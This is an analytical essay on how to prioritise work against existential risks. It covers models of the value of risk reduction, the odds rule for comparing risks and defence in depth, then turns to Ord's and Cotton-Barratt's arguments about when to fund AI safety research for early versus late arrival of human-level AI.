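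Thorstad's other example starts from a far more optimistic picture, in which humanity survives the next thousand years and then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million to slightly raise the chance of this future with spending it on a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. The first option is better if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to a star five light-years away, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%. He also accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill the available space much faster than people would.

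### Years instead of centuries

A model whose shortest unit is a century can't represent the difference between a law that lapses after five years and an institution that lasts for fifty. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model with years as the unit and let risk, value and the duration of an action's effects vary separately.

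One of his examples assumes a 20% chance of extinction over the next hundred years, followed by a risk of 0.01% a year, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Without further action, the expected future is worth about 5,117 years of a world like the present one. Halving the risk for five years adds 28.6 such years, because it raises the chance of surviving those five years, and so of reaching the years that follow, by a little over half a percentage point.

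He also considers a more realistic action, which cuts the existing risk by 0.01%, again for five years. The table gives its expected value in present-day years for some of his scenarios. "Great filters" are periods of high risk, so a time of perils has one. One might expect value to grow cubically if people spread through space in all directions.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Cubic growth |
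|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,100 |

The top left figure is the simple model's result, since 0.01% of five years is 0.0005 years. Assuming a time of perils multiplies that value by about 18, and replacing constant value with cubic growth within the time of perils multiplies it by about a further six million. (The report's summary gives 11 million, which doesn't match its table.) A second great filter reduces the value by only about a fifth. So the assumption about growth can matter much more than the number of dangerous periods. In a forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a reader had similarly thought that the long-term case was still quite strong under constant later risk, because v should not be constant.

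Longer-lasting effects are worth more, but with diminishing returns. Under constant risk and value, an effect that lasts 2,000 years is worth only about nine times as much as one that lasts 50, because humanity may not be around for most of the extra time. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later anyway. He leaves adjusting for this last possibility to future work.

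In all these scenarios the expected value is finite, because he assumes that risk settles at some level above zero. If risk started at one in six and kept halving every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving forever, and the expected value would be infinite unless the universe ended. It seems unwise to let a ranking of causes depend on which of these futures someone models, when nobody has evidence about risk a thousand centuries from now.

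### Several risks at once

A funder usually has to choose between risks of very different sizes. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the example of two independent risks, one with a 10% chance of destroying humanity and the other with a 90% chance. Together they leave a 9% chance of survival. Removing the smaller risk raises that to 10%, a gain of one percentage point, while removing the larger raises it to 90%, a gain of 81 points. Removing the larger risk is therefore worth 81 times as much, even though it is only nine times as probable.

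The general rule is to compare independent risks by their odds, p/(1 − p), instead of their probabilities. A 90% risk has odds of 9 and a 10% risk has odds of 1/9, so the ratio is 81 instead of 9. For risks of 10% and 1%, the ratio is 11 instead of 10, so using odds makes a large difference only when at least one of the risks is large.

The value of removing one risk also depends on what happens to the other. Once the 90% risk is gone, removing the 10% risk gains ten percentage points instead of one. People working on separate dangers therefore make each other's work more valuable, much as lower background risk does in Thorstad's calculation. These figures assume that the risks are independent. If the two could never occur together, the ratio would return to nine. If the smaller one occurred only when the larger would have destroyed humanity anyway, removing it alone would gain nothing.

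Ord also proposes that if several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world's resources should be divided among them in proportion to their size. This follows from logarithmic returns, under which the marginal value of work on a risk is its size divided by the resources it already has. *A critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for spending much of the book estimating probabilities and hardly any of it estimating tractability, though he admits that tractability is a key factor. Its example compares a one in six risk from AI with a one in 100,000 risk from asteroids, which makes removing the AI risk about 17,000 times as valuable (20,000 by the odds rule).

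With a ratio that large, a hundredfold difference in tractability wouldn't reverse the order. It easily could for two risks of 3% and 10%, so the complaint is fair for most choices people find difficult. The rule also describes the ideal division for the whole world, so a single donor should give to whichever risk is currently furthest below its share.

Other things being equal, Ord gives priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. People can deal with a later risk when humanity will probably have more resources and understand the danger better, but they can't put off dealing with a risk that strikes soon. Cotton-Barratt had made a related argument for early risks in 2015. A sudden risk leaves little time for others to react once it begins. A sharp risk is unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters of the same kind, which would have persuaded governments to prepare.

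All three are predictions about how much other people will help before it is too late. The formula for neglectedness leaves this out, as the fusion example showed. A slow danger with plenty of early warnings will probably attract much more money later, while a sharp one may never do so. But people also learn which defences work from the small disasters that attract money, so a risk without them may be harder to make progress on as well as more neglected.

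### Prevention, response and resilience

A funder can also choose where to intervene within a single risk. In their 2020 paper on defence in depth, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of protection against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does become global. For an engineered pandemic, the layers might be laboratory security, rapid detection and vaccines, and stocked refuges. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is the product of their failure probabilities.

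Suppose prevention has a 10% chance of failing, response has a 20% chance of failing if prevention does, and resilience has a 5% chance of failing if both do. The risk of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any one of the three chances halves the total risk. A cut of one percentage point lowers the total risk most where the chance of failure is already lowest. Cutting the chance that resilience fails from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the total risk, while cutting the chance that response fails from 20% to 19% removes a twentieth.

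The paper concludes that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three layers. The earlier assumption about returns helps explain why. Suppose each doubling of spending on a layer cuts its chance of failure by 29%. A funder with £90 million then gets the lowest total risk by giving £30 million to each layer. Giving £60 million to one and £15 million to each of the others leaves the risk 41% higher. An equal split is best whichever layer starts out weakest, because the best split depends only on the percentage by which extra spending cuts each layer's chance of failure. The best split would be different for a danger that one of the layers can do little about. For example, a refuge would be a poor defence against a hostile AI system that could search for survivors.

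Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed. That chance can be much higher than the layer's ordinary chance of failure. A vaccine programme that works well in peacetime may not work during a war in which someone releases a pathogen. The paper also discusses risk factors, which are conditions that weaken the defences without directly threatening extinction. If a war between great powers raised each layer's chance of failure by half, it would multiply the risk by about 3.4, even if nobody used a weapon capable of killing everyone.

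## Which kinds of work should come early and which late

A funder who has chosen a risk must still decide which work to pay for now and which to pay for later. In July 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than in another. He described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early, and asked which kinds of work each applies to. The essay has no equations, though he thought quantitative models might add a good deal.

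### The case for waiting

Ord's reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that work is less valuable when people do it long before they understand a threat well. He imagines a researcher who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better thing to study. She couldn't have known this at the start, but starting so early made her rely on luck more than she had to.

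He judged it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later. He had no measurements to support this estimate, but a few moderate doubts would lead to one that low. Suppose the researcher has a 60% chance of picking the right risk, a 50% chance of picking the right approach to it, and a 60% chance that nobody else would have done the work. Multiplying these leaves 18% of the value. If later tools would also halve the effort, the early work is worth 9% as much as later work. If each of the three chances is 80% and later tools would save only a fifth of the effort, it is worth 41% as much.

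This calculation also assumes that the later researcher knows exactly what to do. If later work had only a 50% chance of being useful, the 9% would become 18%. The estimate of one tenth therefore seems possible for research that depends heavily on one guess about the future, but too low for research that would help in many possible futures.

### Four reasons to start early

*Course setting* means changing the direction of a whole effort. In Ord's example, effective altruists may be building up specialist labour for one risk when they need people with more general skills. The sooner they notice, the fewer people they prepare for the wrong job. But someone setting the course in 2014 is as nearsighted as the researcher, and a confident early change could make matters worse. The argument for setting the course early is therefore strongest when people can already recognize the mistake.

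*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in a person's or organization's abilities that need little upkeep, such as a university degree, better time management, or a lower risk that the organization collapses. If a year of training raises a researcher's output by 20%, someone with 30 years left to work gives up one year of output and gains 5.8 years' worth. Someone with four years left gains only 0.6 of a year's worth and should skip the training.

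*Growth* means using labour now to have more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much work after two or three decades. Movement building, which persuades people to join the effort and recruit others, may do much better. Ord thought an early hour of it "could very well" produce a hundred extra hours later. This is possible without compounding. If it takes 160 hours to recruit someone who then works 1,600 hours a year for ten years, each hour of recruiting produces 100 hours of work. Compounding alone would require growth of about 20% a year for 25 years, and Ord expected growth to slow once the most easily persuaded people had joined.

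Ord also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He suggested treating growth as self-improvement if an organization soon reaches a plateau. If an organization would have grown from raising $10,000 a year to a plateau of $1 million a year anyway, getting there five years sooner is worth about $5 million.

*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must be done one after another. However many builders there are, they can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a safeguard needs five stages of research, each lasting two years, a larger budget in the final three years won't produce it. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how to weigh the effect against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

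Nearsightedness affects flexible resources least because their owner can decide how to use them after learning more. Ord lists money, earning potential, political influence and advocates for the cause as examples. Suppose exactly one of four possible dangers will turn out to matter, and nobody knows which. Spending £1 million now on specialist research into one of them buys £250,000 of useful work in expectation. A donor who waits until the right danger is known can spend the full £1 million on it, and even if hurried hiring wastes half, that still buys £500,000 of useful work. However, the donor can't hire people with ten years' experience in a field that nobody has entered, so somebody has to specialize before the need is certain.

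### The dates behind the advice

Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, leaving more of the research on specific risks to later decades. The first three are meta-level work, which improves or enlarges later effort, while research on the risk itself is object-level work. He thought the best career advice might change accordingly, from movement building or course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

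He thought it quite plausible that growth or course setting in 2014 could produce ten times as much value. If he used the same baseline for this figure as for his estimate of one tenth for early research, an hour of early growth work was worth 100 hours of early research. That ratio could apply only to the next few hours of work, because the easiest recruits would soon have joined and recruits would be no use if nobody ever did the research.

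The advice to wait a decade depended on how far away the danger was. For AI, Ord used an FHI survey that Müller and Bostrom later published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040, while the median among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk was about 25 to 35 years away.

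The sample was not a strong basis for precise planning. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied (174 according to Ord's essay), including only 29 of the 100 top authors. Another 72 respondents had attended conferences on human-level AI or its risks. The spread of dates also mattered more than the medians. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, only eight years after the essay, and a 90% chance by 2075. In his later essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argued for planning around a wide range of dates.

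The spread is a particular problem for work with great serial depth. If the chance of human-level AI rose steadily from 10% by 2022 to 50% by 2040, a ten-year chain of research had about a 14% chance of finishing too late if begun in 2014, and about a 37% chance if begun in 2024. Ord later added a paragraph to FHI's copy of the essay, in which he accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing some object-level work early as a hedge against AI arriving sooner than expected.

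### Bostrom on discoveries that can wait

Bostrom made a related argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes it at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. Bostrom wrote that a discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be small even when the information is important. For example, solving a problem that others would soon have solved probably does the world little good, even if it wins a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

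Cotton-Barratt had similarly valued research by how much sooner an extra pound brings a solution. Bostrom drew the broader conclusion that humanity could leave some of the eternal questions of philosophy and mathematics to more capable successors, while the best minds worked on making sure there would be such successors. He explained in a footnote that he meant this at the margin. He wanted some very able people to change subject, but not everyone to give up pure mathematics.

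Haggstrom found this "wise and balanced" but pointed out an oddity. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known problem, on the same day. Suppose that if neither group had worked on it, the proof would have taken another ten years, and that a second proof adds nothing. Then neither group on its own brought the proof forward, since the other had it anyway, but together they brought it forward by ten years.

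The oddity mostly disappears if one values the work before the outcome is known. If each group had an independent 50% chance of success, each had a 25% chance of being the only one to succeed, so its expected contribution was 2.5 years. A researcher deciding whether to start needs this number, and it doesn't become zero if the other group also succeeds.

A commenter on Haggstrom's blog raised the harder problem that nobody knows when a result will be needed. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is now more than a century old. A 50-year delay in proving it wouldn't have mattered to Google, but a 200-year delay would have. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to choose their problems under uncertainty anyway. This is fair, but it means that judging a problem can wait is also a forecast, and it may be wrong for the same reasons as a forecast about which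 risk will matter.

Bostrom argues that AI safety should come before metaphysics because safety work has a deadline. This does not mean the work should begin at once, since a safety result from 2016 has little value if others would have found it by 2025 and nobody needed it before 2035. Grace (2015) summarizes Bostrom's priorities in *Superintelligence 29*, her notes for an online reading group. He favoured strategic analysis and capacity building, including a network of well-informed donors, and listed technical safety work among other things that might be cost-effective. This is close to Ord's ranking, but the two worked at the same institute, so their agreement is not much extra evidence.

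Ord's tenfold figure for growth, like his figure for research, has to be checked against what would have happened anyway. If the recruit in the earlier example would have joined two years later without persuasion, each hour of recruiting adds 20 hours of work instead of 100.

Some people thought AI safety could wait much longer. Grace's notes quote Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who compared working on it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He expected any real problem to be perhaps hundreds of years away and didn't know how to work on it productively. A member of the reading group agreed that missing knowledge made technical work harder, but replied that overcrowding on Mars would be obvious when it came, while the point at which technical work on AI becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The same reader suggested that researchers who preferred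 to wait could name a sign that would change their minds, such as an AI system passing some test of human-like performance. Ord's plan would have benefited from such a sign too, since a decade is a rather arbitrary wait.

### A research programme begun in 2014

Researchers who started work on AI safety in 2014 would have had to guess how people would build advanced AI before developing techniques for a particular kind of system. Müller and Bostrom had asked their survey respondents which approaches might contribute most to building it, and let them choose several.

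| Approach | Share of respondents choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computers | 37% |
| Very large datasets | 36% |
| A method nobody yet knew | 33% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on very large datasets with a lot of computing power. About 60% of the respondents had not chosen neural networks. A team that followed the most popular answers and developed safety methods for cognitive architectures would probably have wasted much of its effort, as Ord feared. Choosing neural networks would have been right, but the team would have had only small systems to experiment on. Work on questions that arise for almost any design, such as how to tell whether a machine has the intended goals, would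 probably have stayed useful for longer.

Under Bostrom's test, the value of a discovery also depends on when anyone would need it. Suppose that in 2017 the team finds a way to check a system's goals, that other people would have found it in 2023, and that the first system requiring it appears in 2030. The discovery is worth nothing, because no one needs the method during the six years gained. But if the method is only the start of a ten-year chain of research, the discovery means that the finished safeguard is ready in 2027 instead of 2033, in time for the 2030 system. Bostrom allowed for such cases, saying that an early result can be very valuable when it supports further work that is itself important and urgent.

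Serial depth therefore seems to be the main effect that could justify early research for its direct results. It is also the effect Ord was least sure of, and it is very hard to estimate in advance. A team in 2014 could not have listed the stages between its first result and a working safeguard, so it could not have known whether it was starting too early or too late.

### What early research buys besides results

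The five researchers would also have produced benefits other than safety methods, several of which Ord named as caveats. Some specialist research may be needed to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter, which helps with course setting. Early papers can give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. They also help with fundraising and recruitment, because a movement would find it very hard to keep going if all its work stayed abstract for long.

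These side benefits could easily be larger than the direct one. Ord's figure would make a year of research in 2014 worth a tenth of a year of later research. If that year also had a 10% chance of recruiting someone who would otherwise have done something else, and who then worked on the problem for ten years, it would add an average of one year of later work, bringing its total value to 1.1 years of later research.

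In July 2014, a commenter on Ord's essay thought such benefits called for more research early on. The commenter wrote that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research, and that trying something concrete teaches things that planning would not. Ord's caveats already cover most of this. He would say that the research is worth doing early for its effects on direction and growth, and the commenter would presumably accept that.

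Ord's position then becomes difficult to test, because a funder could defend almost any early project by claiming that it built credibility or trained people. The reason for funding research still matters when choosing projects. A funder who wants to learn whether a risk is real should prefer a cheap study that could change people's minds to a long one that assumes the answer, while a funder who wants to attract recruits should judge the research by how many it brings in.

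The commenter also observed that people who put off the work may never do it, because they may lose interest or the movement may disband. If each person has a 5% chance of dropping out every year, 60% remain after ten years. Waiting is still better by Ord's figure, because 60% of full value is much more than a tenth. The dropout rate would have to be about 20% a year to make early research as good as waiting. But if early research is worth 41% of later research, as under the milder assumptions above, a rate of about 9% is enough.

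The commenter also pointed out that people have different strengths. An excellent AI researcher should probably do AI research, and an excellent persuader should build the movement. Ord's advice allowed for these differences because it concerned the whole portfolio of labour.

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett put the essay back on the front page of the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the movement should have put more into community growth over the past decade and less into research. One commenter replied that the community still had too little talent and power for large problems, and that several good sources of growth had lost people and money, but hesitated to criticize a decade that had been a marked success. Another commenter's answer was based largely on thinking short AI timelines less likely than the people who dominated the discussion did. The few replies can't settle whether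 Ord's ordering was right, and none compared what a year of recruiting and a year of research had produced.

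## Weighting effort towards scenarios where the risk comes soon

Ord's advice to leave most research to later decades works only if the danger is still decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if the danger might come sooner, people should, all else being equal, do more of the work early and give extra weight to risks that might come early.

The argument has three premises. First, nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Second, extra work on a problem has diminishing returns. Third, a danger that arrives later will have received more work, because there will have been more years to work on it and probably more people working each year.

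Suppose that researchers will have put 1,000 years of work into AI safety if advanced AI arrives in 15 years, and 10,000 years of work if it arrives in 45. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of work raises the chance of success ten times as much in the first case. If the early date is a fifth as likely as the late one, preparing for it is still worth twice as much. With constant returns, or with the same total work in both cases, it would be worth a fifth as much. Ord agreed that the effect can be large.

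### Two scenarios for AI

In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt applied the argument to AI using two scenarios. In AI-soon, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, or by 2035. In AI-later, this happens in 20 to 70 years, or between 2035 and 2085. He left out longer timelines because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them. He put the boundary between the scenarios roughly where he thought the best strategies diverged, but moving it doesn't change the algebra.

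Persuading students to enter the field makes sense if AI is decades away. If it comes soon, those students may finish their training too late, so researchers should work directly on problems such as how to give an AI system the intended goals. They may also have to guess what kind of system is coming and look for a solution that works only for that kind. Cotton-Barratt therefore preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a single plan for both scenarios.

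### The value of direct work

The first model compares the direct effect of a little extra work on each problem. S stands for the AI-soon safety problem and L for the AI-later one. For either problem X:

- p(X) is the probability that people will face it.
- r(X) is the total resources, past and future, that everyone will have put into it by the time they need a solution.
- n(X) is the relevance of a unit of work done now, compared with a unit done when AI is almost here. This is the nearsightedness factor.
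- m(X) is the probability that one extra unit of work now solves the problem.
- v(X) is the expected value of that unit.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. The extra unit matters only if people face the problem, so v(X) = p(X) × m(X).
2. Under logarithmic returns, one more fully relevant unit raises the chance of success by c(X)/r(X), where c(X) is a constant that reflects beliefs about the problem's difficulty.
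3. A unit of work done now counts as only n(X) relevant units, so m(X) = c(X) × n(X)/r(X).
4. Dividing the value for S by the value for L, and treating the two constants as equal, gives

**v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]**

The total that matters is the one reached by the time AI arrives, because a safeguard that isn't ready by then is no use. Cotton-Barratt also weights this total by relevance, so ten years of work on the wrong kind of system might count as only one year.

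Cotton-Barratt's appendix keeps the ratio c(S)/c(L). In his box model, each constant is 1 divided by the width of the box, so it depends only on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio is 2, and he thought it would rarely be larger. That is reasonable if both problems are equally likely to be soluble. But if researchers think the early problem has a 20% chance of being soluble with any realistic effort, and the later one a 60% chance, the omitted ratio of these probabilities cuts the value of early work to a third.

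The appendix also explains that p(X) is an absolute probability, so it should allow for the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilization before AI arrives. This makes little difference here, because even at Ord's estimate of one in six per century for all existential risks, waiting an extra 35 years lowers p(L) by only about 6%.

The model compares two kinds of work on existential risk, so it doesn't require weighing existential risk against more ordinary goods. The ratio of two values can also be easier to estimate than the values themselves. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in an earlier post that when the same unknowns affect two causes, someone may be unsure of the value of each by a factor of 100 but have a much better idea of how they compare. This seems to apply to AI-soon and AI-later, since estimates of both depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

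### When work attracts more work

In the first model, extra work doesn't change how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so he made the opposite extreme assumption in his second model, that work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Raising the total work ever done on a problem by 1% then leaves that total 1% higher at every later date.

If h(X) is the work done on X so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h(X). By the deadline, that unit has become r(X)/h(X) units, each of which raises the chance of success by c(X)/r(X). The final total cancels, and the gain is c(X)/h(X) whenever AI arrives. With equal constants, the ratio is

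**v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]**

For example, suppose researchers have done 100 years of work on a problem and someone adds one more. That addition will have grown to ten years of work if AI arrives when the total is 1,000, and to 100 years if AI arrives when the total is 10,000. It is 1% of the total in both cases, so under logarithmic returns it raises the chance of success by the same amount.

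The nearsightedness terms are gone, presumably because research can attract people to a field even if its results prove useless. The appendix adds a ratio of the two fields' growth rates, which Cotton-Barratt dropped from the simple version because it was unlikely to be large. The growth rate cancels in the derivation above anyway.

He thought two of the assumptions were probably unrealistic in a way that favours AI-later: that work already done is the main cause of growth, and that growth continues until people need the solution. If the field were going to reach a fixed size by 2040 whatever happened in 2015, an early recruit would make it grow sooner but would make little difference to its size in 2060. He said his assumption that work on one problem never attracts work on the other was also unrealistic, but he couldn't tell which way it biased the answer.

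### What the FHI researchers estimated

To put numbers into the formulas, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate the four ratios. They discussed the first ratio before answering, but did not discuss the other three.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
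| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra direct work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as extra direct work on the later one. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so if only growth counts, work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

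These are a few guesses from colleagues at one institute, and the discussion may have made the probability estimates more similar. At least half of the eight lie between 0.17 and 0.22. A ratio of 0.22 means that if human-level AI arrives within 70 years, there is an 18% chance that it comes in the first 20. The person who estimated 1.7 thought the early period more likely than the later one, although the report says almost everyone agrees that the later period is more likely.

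Müller and Bostrom's survey, which Ord had used to argue for waiting, gives a higher ratio than the FHI median. A straight line between its median figures for 2022 and 2040 gives about a 39% chance of human-level AI by 2035, which leaves 51% to 61% for the 50 years after that. The ratio is then about 0.7. At that ratio, early work is worth about ten times as much as later work in the first model and about twice as much in the second.

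The median of 10 for total work also looks low for a field that people expected to grow. Suppose AI arrives after 10 years in one scenario and 45 in the other, and ignore past work and differences in relevance. If the field does the same amount of work every year, the later total is 4.5 times the earlier one. If the work grows by 4% a year, the later total is 10 times the earlier one, and at 10% a year it is 45 times. The respondents may have expected the field to grow slowly, or they may have heavily discounted the early work that counts towards the later total. The report doesn't give their reasons.

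The estimate of 0.5 for relevance is harder to understand. It means that work done in 2015 would suit a problem decades away twice as well as one that might arrive within 20 years. Nearsightedness should have the opposite effect, unless the respondent was thinking of basic research that takes more than 20 years to become useful.

### How easily the answer changes

The table shows how the value of early work, relative to later work, depends on the inputs.

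| Assumption | Direct work | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimates | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Lowest estimate of every ratio | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Highest estimate of every ratio | 153 | 17 |
| AI-soon has a 1% chance, AI-later 50% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities from Müller and Bostrom's survey | 10 | 2 |
| Marginal value falls with the square root of total work | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Marginal value falls with the 1.5th power of total work | 10 | 2.1 |

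The lowest and highest rows are extreme, because few people would give the lowest or the highest estimate for everything. A less extreme test is to keep the median probability ratio and try all 25 pairs of estimates for relevance and total work. Early work comes out ahead in 19 of these pairs in the first model, but in the second model it is ahead for only two of the five estimates of work done so far. Anyone who accepted the highest estimate of the probability ratio, 1.7, would favour early work in both models whatever they thought about the other ratios.

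Cotton-Barratt used the 1% in the fourth row elsewhere in the report, as an example of a reasonable probability for AI-soon. It is far from his colleagues' median. Combined with 50% for AI-later, it would reverse the first model's result.

The last two rows test the assumption of logarithmic returns, which he admitted was "doing quite a bit of work". Suppose marginal value is proportional to x^(−η), where x is total work and η is a positive number. Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1. In the first model, the term for total work becomes [r(L)/r(S)]^η. If r(L)/r(S) is 10, this term is 3.2 when η is 0.5 and 32 when η is 1.5. Early and later work are equally valuable when η is about 0.48.

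In the second model, an extra unit today still becomes r(X)/h(X) units by the deadline, but each is worth r(X)^(−η), so the final total no longer cancels and the ratio is multiplied by [r(L)/r(S)]^(η − 1). If returns diminish slowly, the later scenario gains because its field has longer to grow and the extra people are still useful. If returns diminish quickly, both models favour early work.

A value near 0.5 is plausible for AI safety, because it corresponds to Wagner-Döbler's square-root law for young disciplines. His count of notable scientists may be a poor guide to the chance of averting a catastrophe. But if young fields do follow this law, AI-soon was only just neglected enough in 2015 to make up for its lower probability.

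### Averaging over unknown totals

Nobody knows how much work a problem will receive, so r(S) and r(L) are uncertain. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/r. Its expected value therefore depends on the average of 1/r, and Cotton-Barratt warned that the last term in his formula should be the average of 1/r(S) divided by the average of 1/r(L).

Suppose the early problem will certainly receive 500 years of work, while the later one is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 9,000. An extra year of work on the later problem is worth nine times as much if the total is 1,000 as if it is 9,000. The average of 1/r(L) is 1/1,800, so the correct ratio is 1,800/500, or 3.6. Dividing the average amounts of work, 5,000 and 500, would give 10. With the other medians unchanged, using 3.6 instead of 10 lowers the first model's answer from 3.3 to 1.2.

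*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through the general case. If X is positive and uncertain, the average of 1/X is larger than 1 divided by the average of X, by Jensen's inequality. If the logarithm of X is normally distributed with variance σ² (a lognormal distribution), the first figure is e^(σ²) times the second. This ratio is about seven for someone whose 90% range for total work covers a factor of 100.

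The correction favours whichever scenario has the more uncertain total. Uncertainty about future interest in AI safety mostly affects AI-later, while uncertainty about the date has a larger effect on AI-soon, because a few years can multiply the total. Suppose the field has done no work so far and will do the same amount every year, and that AI is equally likely to arrive in each year within a scenario. Dividing the average totals gives a ratio of 4.3, while the correct calculation gives 7.3. The difference comes mainly from the small chance that AI arrives within a few years, when an extra unit of work would be a large part of the total. If the field had already done five years' worth of work, the correct ratio would be only 3.5.

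The model is also least believable here, because it gives the most weight to the earliest dates, when researchers would have the least chance of finishing anything. The formula counts total resources but has no term for serial depth, which is a serious weakness in the case for early work. Suppose turning new research into a working safeguard always takes more than ten years. Work done today would then be worthless if AI arrived within ten years, and the ratio would fall from 7.3 to 1.4. With the median estimates for probability and relevance, early work would be worth 0.45 times as much as later work, instead of 2.4 times.

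### Work that helps in both scenarios

The models treat each unit of work as aimed at one scenario or the other. In *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what AI-soon work looks like and whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research counted. The reader didn't know how to judge how much labour each scenario was receiving. Someone who can't sort existing research into the two categories can't estimate r or h.

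Cotton-Barratt replied that he had deliberately avoided taking a position on this, though he accepted that it affected the estimates. He suggested a systematic review of what might be useful if AI came soon. He also suggested studying the most plausible designs for advanced AI, developing ways to contain a system, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn them easily. He thought some relevant work might already be under way in cybersecurity. He thought all of his suggestions could be worth trying, even though they might prove useless in hindsight.

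Most of these would have some value if AI came later. Suppose that half the value of any piece of work carries over to the other scenario, and the other inputs stay the same. In the first model, a unit aimed at AI-soon is worth 3.3 for that scenario plus 0.5 for the other, or 3.8. A unit aimed at AI-later is worth 1 plus half of 3.3, or 2.65. The ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.4 in the first model and rises from 0.66 to 0.87 in the second, so the choice between scenarios matters less when work carries over.

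Carry-over may not be equal in both directions, however. A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay about broad timelines expected work on early scenarios to carry over fairly well to later ones, and the reverse to be less true in practice, though this was an impression given without data. If half of the early work's value carries over but only a tenth of the later work's, the ratios become 2.9 and 1.1, so early work is slightly ahead even when only growth counts. But a safety method designed for one company's current system might be useless for a system built 30 years later.

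Researchers can move on to later problems even when their earlier results don't apply. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that research aimed at early AI builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. A commenter on the LessWrong page had made a similar suggestion about the research grants that the Future of Life Institute was about to make with money from Elon Musk. The commenter suggested that grants for AI-soon research might create an environment that also produced more and better research for AI-later. This carryover goes against the second model's assumption that the two fields grow independently, and it strengthens the case for early work.

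Some work for AI-later can also wait. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2035, researchers can start much of it then, with a better idea of what they need. Both models compare a unit of work today on S with a unit today on L, and neither accounts for whether the work on L would be worth more in 20 years. But a training programme or a new research field may need those 20 years, and Forethought warns that postponing such work sometimes has drawbacks.

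### What the report recommended

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between his two models, which he had designed to err in opposite directions. He considered the functional form his main contribution and was hesitant to take the models' output literally.

His firmest conclusion was that work on the two scenarios is of similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. This holds across nearly all the cases above, though the most extreme combination of estimates gives a factor of 153. People should therefore pay attention to the quality of particular projects. In the Cotton-Barratt post on comparing causes, the value of a project is the value of its area multiplied by how well the project does compared with the area as a whole. If AI-soon work is typically 3.3 times as valuable as AI-later work, an AI-later project four times as good as the typical one is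 still better than a typical AI-soon project.

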